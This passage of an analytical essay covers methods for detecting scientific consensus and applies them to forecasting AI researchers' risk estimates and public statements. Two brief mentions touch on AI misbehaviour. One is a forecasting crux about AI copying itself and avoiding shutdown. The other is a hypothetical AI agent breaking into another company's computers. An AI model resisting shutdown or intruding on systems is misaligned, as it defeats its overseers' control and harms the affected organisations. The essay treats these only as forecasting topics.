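Suppose a literature has two equally large communities and 100 citations. If authors cited papers at random, about half the citations would stay within a community. If 90 stay within one, the modularity is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If only 60 do ten years later, the modularity has fallen to 0.10, which suggests that the communities are merging.

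Shwed and Bearman first tried the method on six questions that scientists already considered settled, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. These included the findings that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. In all six cases, divisions became less important as consensus formed. They then turned to two ongoing disputes, over whether cell phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism.

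In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) describe smoking research in the 1950s as cyclical, because it kept returning to old questions. Climate change research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions in new areas. Research on autism and vaccines was flat, because scientists were answering outside critics whose objections had little bearing on the science. A public dispute can therefore be loud even when researchers are little divided.

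The method detects consensus but doesn't predict it. Testing it on settled questions shows only whether it can detect agreement that people already know about. Researchers also have to wait before concluding that there is a consensus, since a low score might reflect a pause in a cycle. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) applied the method to research on the children of same-sex couples. They found a consensus that these children fare no differently from others, and dated it to the early 2000s, about a decade before their paper.

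Other signs of acceptance come late too. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* lists several, such as textbooks that no longer mention alternative hypotheses and journal editors who no longer want studies that only confirm the claim.

Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. In *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008 but fell sharply after the journals began labeling articles by discipline. The labels almost certainly didn't settle any scientific questions, and the general rise may only mean that researchers were specializing. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports that modularity fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 in research on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. It interprets the fall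 as a sign that the research area was consolidating, but researchers in the area may not have thought the impact factor was a good measure. *On the Stability of Community Detection Algorithms on Longitudinal Citation Data* (2009) also cautions that methods designed for social networks may not suit citations, which only point backward in time.

### Citations that attack

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as a positive tie and a lack of citations as disagreement. Scientists also cite papers to criticize them. In the example above, 40 of the 100 later citations cross from one community to the other. If most of them are criticisms, the method would show growing agreement when the dispute was most intense. Bruggeman and colleagues proposed separating positive citations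 from negative ones.

Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the communities were for. They also called the proposed solution self-defeating, because an expert would have to judge which citations were negative, and their method was meant to avoid such judgments. Their objection to the solution is fair, since a supporter and an opponent of prions might classify the same citation differently, but the problem remains. Language models could now classify citations at little expense, and it would be worth checking whether the results for smoking or climate change hold when negative citations are removed.

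This method would be hard to apply to a new concern about a hazard. Most papers on mirror life cite the 2024 warning in *Science*, whether they accept it or not, so the literature would probably look united from the start. There are also too few papers to divide into several periods. The network's biggest omission is researchers who think a danger is too silly to discuss, since they don't write papers about it. Before 2022 this would have excluded most machine learning researchers from a network of papers on AI risk. A forecaster could still use the method later, once a concern has hundreds of papers, to see whether the literature has split into camps.

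### Subfields that lost attention

In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (2025), Kang, Danziger and colleagues came closer to making predictions. They followed 28,504 biomedical subfields, each made up of papers closely related to one starting paper, and asked which would suddenly lose citations.

Researchers calculated how much a subfield's annual citations had changed from two years earlier, then standardized the change using the subfield's own average and standard deviation. They counted a collapse if the score was below −2.64, which put that year in the worst 0.5% for all subfields, and citations continued to fall on average afterwards. By 2019, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7%, had collapsed.

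The predictor was diffusion, meaning how far ideas had spread from the people and topics they started with. A computer model placed each paper in two abstract spaces, a social one where papers were close if their authors belonged to the same networks of collaborators, and a scientific one where papers were close if they dealt with similar medical topics. A subfield's diffusion was the average distance between its papers and the recent papers that cited them.

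Two papers illustrate the difference. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might repair it. The paper received 55.4% of its 887 citations within five years, but the groups citing it didn't become more distant over time. Other laboratories couldn't replicate such findings, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and a partner hospital recommended retracting more than 30 of Anversa's papers because of false or fabricated data. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 11.6% of its 2,469 citations in its first five years, but increasingly distant groups cited it. Two pioneers of cancer immunotherapy won the Nobel Prize in 2018.

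The same pattern appeared across the subfields, though much more weakly. Among the tenth of subfields with the least social diffusion, 22.5% had collapsed by age 20, compared with 13.7% of the middle group and 9.1% of the tenth with the most. The odds of collapse were 74% higher for subfields one standard deviation below average diffusion than for those one standard deviation above, after adjusting for size, growth, citations and other factors. The supplement to the preprint, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), also gives estimates without those adjustments, which imply odds about 55% higher.

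These figures can be turned into a likelihood ratio. If the three groups had fixed members, the overall rate of collapse by age 20 would be

0.1 × 22.5% + 0.8 × 13.7% + 0.1 × 9.1% ≈ 14.1%.

Learning that a subfield is in the least diffused tenth raises its odds of collapse from about 0.16 (14.1 ÷ 85.9) to 0.29 (22.5 ÷ 77.5), a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio is rough because subfields can move between groups from year to year. But it is close to the ratio of 2 for a narrower version of an idea, and it is based on thousands of subfields instead of seven cases. Even so, more than three-quarters of the least diffused subfields had not collapsed by age 20. Kang and colleagues measured diffusion a year before the outcome, but they estimated the relationship from the same data they used to describe it. A better test would be to publish a list of vulnerable subfields now and check in ten years which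 ones have collapsed.

Subfields were also more likely to collapse if elite scientists wrote a larger share of the papers in them. Kang and colleagues infer that when a famous group's findings don't spread, others have tried to extend them and failed. That happened with Anversa, but in other subfields nobody may have tried. Kang and colleagues also suspect that close-knit groups' results are less likely to hold up elsewhere because their members share assumptions and methods. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) makes the related argument that the more scientists work together, the less each additional piece of work adds to what they can be certain of as a group.

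In more than 80% of the collapsed subfields, researchers acknowledged new grants after the collapse. Continued funding is therefore weak evidence that scientists still take an idea seriously.

The warning about mirror life would probably get a low diffusion score because one small group organized much of the discussion. That is a reason to look for support outside the group. But the 38 authors came from many specialties, and an ecologist and a chemist might count as socially close under this measure just because they wrote the paper together. Kang and colleagues also note that small, dense networks may be necessary to start risky projects. Any comparison with older subfields should also allow for the date. Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) summarizes research showing that new ideas spread beyond their home fields much less than they did four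 decades ago, partly because scientific language has become more specialized.

A collapse in citations also wouldn't show why a worry about a hazard had faded. Researchers might have found the danger was small, precautions might have worked, or people might have lost interest.

### When a leading scientist dies

Planck's principle holds that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. Messeri's geologists didn't follow it, and Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) note in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that other direct tests also gave it little support. They instead studied ordinary biomedical research, examining what happened to a subfield when one of its stars died.

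"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. The researchers matched the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive, and compared how publication changed after the deaths. Publication trends in the two groups had been similar beforehand, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the later difference.

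Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase was greatest among the most influential papers, with those that ended up in the top 1% by citations rising by about 38%. Most of the new authors were established researchers from other fields, rather than young scientists or the star's old rivals, and they worked on the subfield's main questions with newer ideas.

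The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently served on NIH grant review panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Outsiders published 13% more after a star with above-average citations died, but only about 4% more after a less cited one did. They also seemed to enter less readily when the star's collaborators formed a tight clique or controlled more of the funding, though these differences were not all statistically significant.

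This evidence supports a weaker claim than Planck's. The deaths changed who worked on a subject, but nobody measured whether the survivors changed their minds. The newcomers' papers did not generally overturn earlier findings. Science as a whole did not produce more either, because the newcomers reduced their work on previous subjects by a similar amount.

Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results outside the life sciences. In a young field the founders are usually alive, and growth can change the membership much faster than deaths do. If a field grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up more than half of it after four years. The opinions of graduate students might therefore be a better guide to the near future of AI research than the ages of its leaders. A famous skeptic who changes sides might also make a concern safer to raise, much as a death makes a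 subfield easier to enter, but the study can't show that. The importance of outsiders does seem to carry over. Immunologists and ecologists supplied much of the argument about mirror life, and their entry didn't depend on anyone's death.

### Papers that were ignored for decades

Researchers who study citations call papers "sleeping beauties" if they attract little notice for years and then become widely cited. Qing Ke and colleagues looked for them among 22 million papers in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015). They plotted each paper's citations by year and drew a straight line from its publication to its peak. The further the actual citations fell below the line, the higher the paper scored as a sleeping beauty.

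Suppose nobody cites a paper for 20 years, and then 40 papers cite it in year 20. The line rises by two citations a year, so the yearly gaps between it and the paper's actual citations are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 38. They add up to a score of 380. A paper whose citations rose along the line would score 0. The full formula also divides each gap by that year's citations if there was more than one.

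Papers' scores for delayed recognition formed a continuous range, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so it is less exceptional than a few famous examples suggest. Many of the highest-scoring papers became popular when researchers in another field found a use for them.

The score cannot predict an awakening, because it depends on the later peak in citations. In year 19 the paper in the example would still have scored 0, like any paper that nobody ever cites. Researchers would need to find features that distinguish papers that will later gain attention from those that never will. Citations are also an imperfect measure of neglect. One of the highest scorers is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on an apparent paradox in quantum mechanics. Its citations rose sharply only in the 1990s, but physicists had been arguing about it since it was published.

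Decades of neglect are weak evidence against a concern about a hazard. Griffith's 1967 proposal about proteins and the 1992 letter about mirror life were both largely ignored for years. But thousands of other letters were ignored too, most of them probably for good reason. Activity in other fields may be more useful to a forecaster, since an old warning could become more likely to revive when people with a different specialty start working on the same technology.

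### How many people it takes

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a minority can change what a group does. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of about 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. The players saw only their own partners' answers, yet each group soon settled on a single name.

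The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. When they made up less than about 25% of a group, hardly anyone else adopted the new name for long. At about 25% or more, the new name spread to between 72% and 100% of the group, and in one case a single additional confederate made the difference.

The reason is similar to the one in Granovetter's model. Players used what recent partners had said to guess what their next partner would say. A player who happened to meet several confederates in a row had good reason to switch to the new name, and each switch made that name more common for everyone else. When confederates were a small minority, such runs happened too rarely, so players who switched soon switched back.

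The critical share can differ from 25%. Earlier estimates ranged from about 10% to 40%, and in the study's mathematical model the share depends on how many past rounds people remember. The experiment also can't locate the tipping point very precisely, because it used ten small groups, and in a group of 20 one person is 5% of the total.

The experiment is most relevant to the lowest level of acceptance, because whether a scientist can mention a worry without embarrassment is partly a convention. It showed that a convention can look completely stable while the minority opposing it grows from 10% to 20%, and then collapse. The experiment is much less relevant to belief, because no name for a face is truer than another and players who switched lost only a few mismatched rounds. A scientist deciding whether to take up a concern about a hazard may think it is false, and may lose grants or friends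 by taking it up.

Scientists don't meet at random either, and they know who the committed people are. The players couldn't tell a confederate from an ordinary partner, but an AI researcher can dismiss a colleague as someone who always talks about extinction. It is also unclear which group the 25% figure should apply to. The 1,171 employees who signed the July 2026 statement were a small share of the world's AI researchers but may have been a large share of the people some of their colleagues worked with every day. To use the figure, a forecaster would need to know who talks to whom, and how many of those people will keep raising the subject when nobody agrees with them.

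## Forecasting expert opinion about AI

Over the next two years, AI researchers' public statements about the danger of AI will probably change more than the typical researcher's beliefs. This happened in 2023, and studies of how people revise their estimates of AI risk suggest why. Forecasting whether experts will be more worried therefore requires at least two questions, one about their beliefs and one about their public statements, because the answers could differ.

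### Two questions

- Belief: Among researchers with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML, will the median probability of an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run outcome be 10% or more? The first survey to use AI Impacts' wording after January 1, 2027 decides the answer, if it has at least 500 responses and appears by December 31, 2028.
- Public speech: By December 31, 2028, will at least 10% of the people who were AAAI fellows on January 1, 2027 have signed the same public statement saying that AI could cause human extinction and calling for legal limits on its development? The statement must have first appeared after January 1, 2027.

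If nobody publishes a suitable survey in time, the belief question should be voided, not answered "no". Survey results can appear slowly, as they did for AI Impacts' 2024 survey.

For the median answer to double from 5% in 2023 to 10%, half the respondents would have to answer 10% or more. In 2023, 38% already did, so only another 12 in every 100 would have to raise their answers, about a fifth of those who answered less than 10%. Because people prefer round numbers, the median could stay at 5% while opinion shifts and then jump to 10%, so forecasters should also predict the share of respondents who answer 10% or more.

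AAAI honors established researchers as fellows and publishes their names, so a forecaster knows how many fellows could sign a statement. For most open letters, the number of possible signers is unknown. But the number who sign also depends on whether somebody writes a suitable statement and collects signatures, perhaps in private, as the organizers of the mirror life warning did.

### A starting probability

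The surveys of 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 all had medians below 10%. A rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to such a record, so that something that has never happened doesn't get a probability of zero. It gives

(0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 17%,

or odds of 1 to 5. Leaving out the 2019 survey, which wasn't part of AI Impacts' series, would give 20%.

Some evidence supports keeping forecasts close to past figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and many shorter-term developments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual participants did no better on them than a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many of the questions were about things that, like survey medians, change slowly.

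In theory, if researchers have already taken the available evidence into account, nobody should be able to predict which way their estimates will move next. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) makes this point but also finds that well-known forecasters tend to revise their estimates in the same direction at the same time. They shortened their timelines to human-level AI in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in early 2026. The principle doesn't apply to public statements, since everyone in a field may know that a letter is about to come out.

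The speech question has no such record, so the first step would be to count how many of today's AAAI fellows signed the May 2023 extinction statement.

### Arguments change few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament paid participants for persuading one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that participants disagreed most about AI and calls their failure to converge the study's most puzzling result. Some participants blamed the format, in which mostly anonymous teammates left one another written comments.

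The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with video calls and 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, whom the institute found largely through effective altruism circles. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

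Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4. If many researchers reasoned this way, growing acceptance of the concern would hold down their estimates of the danger. That might help explain why the survey median didn't rise in 2023, though three people are very little evidence.

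Participants also looked for cruxes, open questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. The skeptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations.

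They might not respond enough for a survey to notice. To show how much a good crux matters, the institute gives the example of a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. These average out to the original figure:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

The event would more than triple this person's estimate, but the estimate would still be below 5%, so the survey median would not change.

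Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new information, not because people want to conform. Either way, a few respected converts could have a large effect on their peers.

### Newcomers and people who return

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed counterarguments with a moderator and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

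The respondents' median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between ranges such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

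Soares co-wrote the survey, and people answered it just after listening to him, so some may have felt pressure to agree. Ten experts are also too few to support any conclusion about experts in general. Still, people who already know the arguments could plausibly be harder to persuade with them.

Another way to measure changes of mind is to ask the same people the same question months apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions that 264 experts and superforecasters made in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the same people answered both times, these increases reflect real changes of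 mind, though small ones for nine months of rapid progress.

### After the mathematics results

That survey closed before AI's largest advances in mathematics. In late 2025 the median expert on the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). AI solved one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, within a year. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in about six weeks. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve it together around 2050, according to the Chinese news report *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (凤凰网, 2026).

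These results changed the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research is like the kind of mathematics AI does best, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighboring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask important new mathematical questions. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

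Patel's new forecast is mainly about timing. AI researchers also predicted earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, but their median estimate of the danger stayed the same. So the mathematics results are weaker evidence about the belief question than they might seem.

Young mathematicians reacted more personally. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Woodruff, 2026) presents a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions, taken before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nearly 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty in getting an academic job. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for subscriptions themselves, so their spending was a poor guide to their attitudes.

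People upset about AI may have been more likely to answer, and respondents had to remember how likely they had once been to stay. Their answers also concern their careers, not the risk of an AI catastrophe. But the answers suggest that experts change their minds quickly when AI starts doing their own work. AI researchers may soon be in the same position. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Patel, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

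### Updating on the signals of 2026

The next step is to give each current signal a likelihood ratio for the belief question. The ratios below are guesses meant to show how the method works.

| Signal | Ratio by itself | Ratio given the signals above it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | 2 | 2 |
| Insiders' warnings, September | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Report of a survey majority for slowing AI, November | 2 | 1.5 |
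| Mathematics results, October and November | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| All four multiplied together | 9 | About 4 |
| Probability of a median of 10% or more | 64% | 44% |

If the signals were independent, they would raise the odds from 1:5 to 9:5, a probability of 64%. But the breach prompted some of the warnings, and both may have influenced the survey. The last column therefore estimates how much each signal adds for someone who already knows about the earlier ones, which lowers the probability to 44%. If all four reflect the same underlying change, it would be safer to count only one ratio of 2, which gives 29%. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem. It hadn't measured how its cruxes were related, so it couldn't say how people would respond to several at once.

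Insiders' warnings get a low ratio because many came from people who study AI safety for a living. For example, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. By November, Christiano was giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies pressed ahead as fast as they could, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A warning from someone who works on making models faster would be better evidence of what the typical researcher thinks.

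The November survey's ratio could rise or fall once its sample and wording are available. Another study is too unclear to include because the article about it gives two different findings. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, but according to its headline, one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

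A forecast of 30 to 45% for the belief question seems reasonable. A forecast much above 60% would require counting several reactions to the same few months as separate evidence.

The same signals should probably shift forecasts of what experts will say publicly more than forecasts of their risk estimates, because people can agree about what to do without agreeing about the risk. One skeptic in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance. In a November 2026 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that they agreed a serious plan was needed in either case. Both might sign a statement despite their different estimates.

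### The same exercise in 2022 and early 2026

Suppose someone in June 2022 had made both kinds of forecast for the end of 2023. They could have seen two surveys with medians of 5% or less, a few safety teams, some research funding and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". On belief, they would have correctly predicted little change in the median.

To predict what experts would say publicly, forecasters might have asked whether the heads of the leading laboratories would sign a statement about extinction. The visible signals had existed for about six years without producing a shift. Even with a likelihood ratio of 2, a 10% base rate gives only an 18% chance of acceptance over ten years, or about 2% a year, but the statement appeared within 12 months.

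This forecaster would have missed ChatGPT. The institute's tournament, which began that month, shows how hard it was to foresee AI progress. On four measures of that progress, including whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. But better forecasts of AI progress could have made the forecast of researchers' beliefs worse, because someone who foresaw GPT-4 would probably have wrongly expected researchers to become more afraid.

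The heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, but a forecaster asked early that year whether they would do so by year's end would probably have said no. There were several signs of renewed worry. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, every forecaster who changed their dates between January and April moved them earlier. Amodei had published a long warning in January, and a poll that month found that 59% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. But the Trump administration was hostile to new limits, and no leading laboratory had paused after the 2023 letter.

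This forecaster would not have predicted the breach or the speed of progress in mathematics. Even forecasts made in the spring quickly looked too cautious. In April and May, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The part of this test about beliefs can't be scored yet, because nobody has published results from a repeated survey conducted after the breach.

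In both years the forecaster would have been wrong about what people said publicly because of an event whose timing was hard to predict. Conditional questions can help. A useful one in January 2026 would have been, "If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, will the head of a leading laboratory call for a slowdown within three months?" A forecaster can answer that without knowing when or whether a breach will happen.

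### Money, newcomers and feedback

Geologists had little financial stake in continental drift, but many AI insiders own shares in the companies they warn about, so their motives are hard to judge. Forecasters should give their warnings a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless the speaker clearly lost something by speaking. Using AAAI fellows for the speech question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because fellows can also work for AI companies.

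The field also changes membership quickly. Suppose that half the authors in the next survey have joined since 2023 and that the others still answer as before, with 38% giving a probability of 10% or more. The median would reach 10% if 62% of the newcomers did so, because

0.5 × 38% + 0.5 × 62% = 50%.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that a survey's average can move solely because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind. Surveying both a new sample and the same people as before would be best. The new sample shows what the field thinks, and the returning respondents show whether anyone was persuaded.

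Forecasts of opinion, like Kuran's forecasts of revolution, can also change what they predict. If a respected group announced that most AI researchers would soon call extinction a serious risk, some of them might feel safer saying so. But if the announcement led governments to take precautions, researchers might lower their estimates, as three of the institute's participants did after GPT-4. A published forecast could therefore make "yes" more likely on the speech question and "no" more likely on the belief question. To guard against this, forecasters can give the forecast to a third party and publish it only after the survey closes.

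### What experts will say and whether they are right

A person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction can, without contradiction, give a 40% chance that researchers' median estimate will reach 10%. The survey will show by the end of 2028 whether the median has reached 10%, but researchers may never learn whether their estimates of the danger were right.

A forecast of when experts will agree that a kind of AI exists is easy to confuse with a forecast of when it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do so this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These are predictions of what the panel will say, and a panelist might think such AI will exist years before most colleagues acknowledge it. The institute had to correct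 an earlier report that confused what panelists believed with what they predicted others would say, as readers noted in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Forecasting records don't yet show whose estimate of the danger to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. That skill is useful for both questions here, but there is no evidence that it makes someone a better judge of the danger.

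### What forecasters and AI systems could add

The tournament's results do support combining many people's forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, and there was weak evidence that it was also more accurate than predicting no change.

AI systems have become good forecasters, at least in contests with short-term questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that they were 20 points behind professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025. By May 2026, AI was approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of all Metaculus users but was still well behind the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes some claims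 about AI's progress and recommends combining superforecasters with AI. The company has a financial interest in this recommendation, but it is probably good advice.

Those contests included few questions like the two here, which take two years to resolve and depend on what a small profession will say. Asking a current model to forecast from mid-2022 would not be a fair test either, because its training data probably covers ChatGPT and the statements that followed. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI beats superforecasters.

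AI systems' main advantage over a human panel is that they can answer far more questions. They could predict how many authors at each conference will mention extinction in their papers, which professors will sign the next open letter, and what the results will be for each question in a planned survey. Many of these predictions could be checked within months, so forecasters would learn how well anyone predicts researchers' opinions before the two larger questions resolve.
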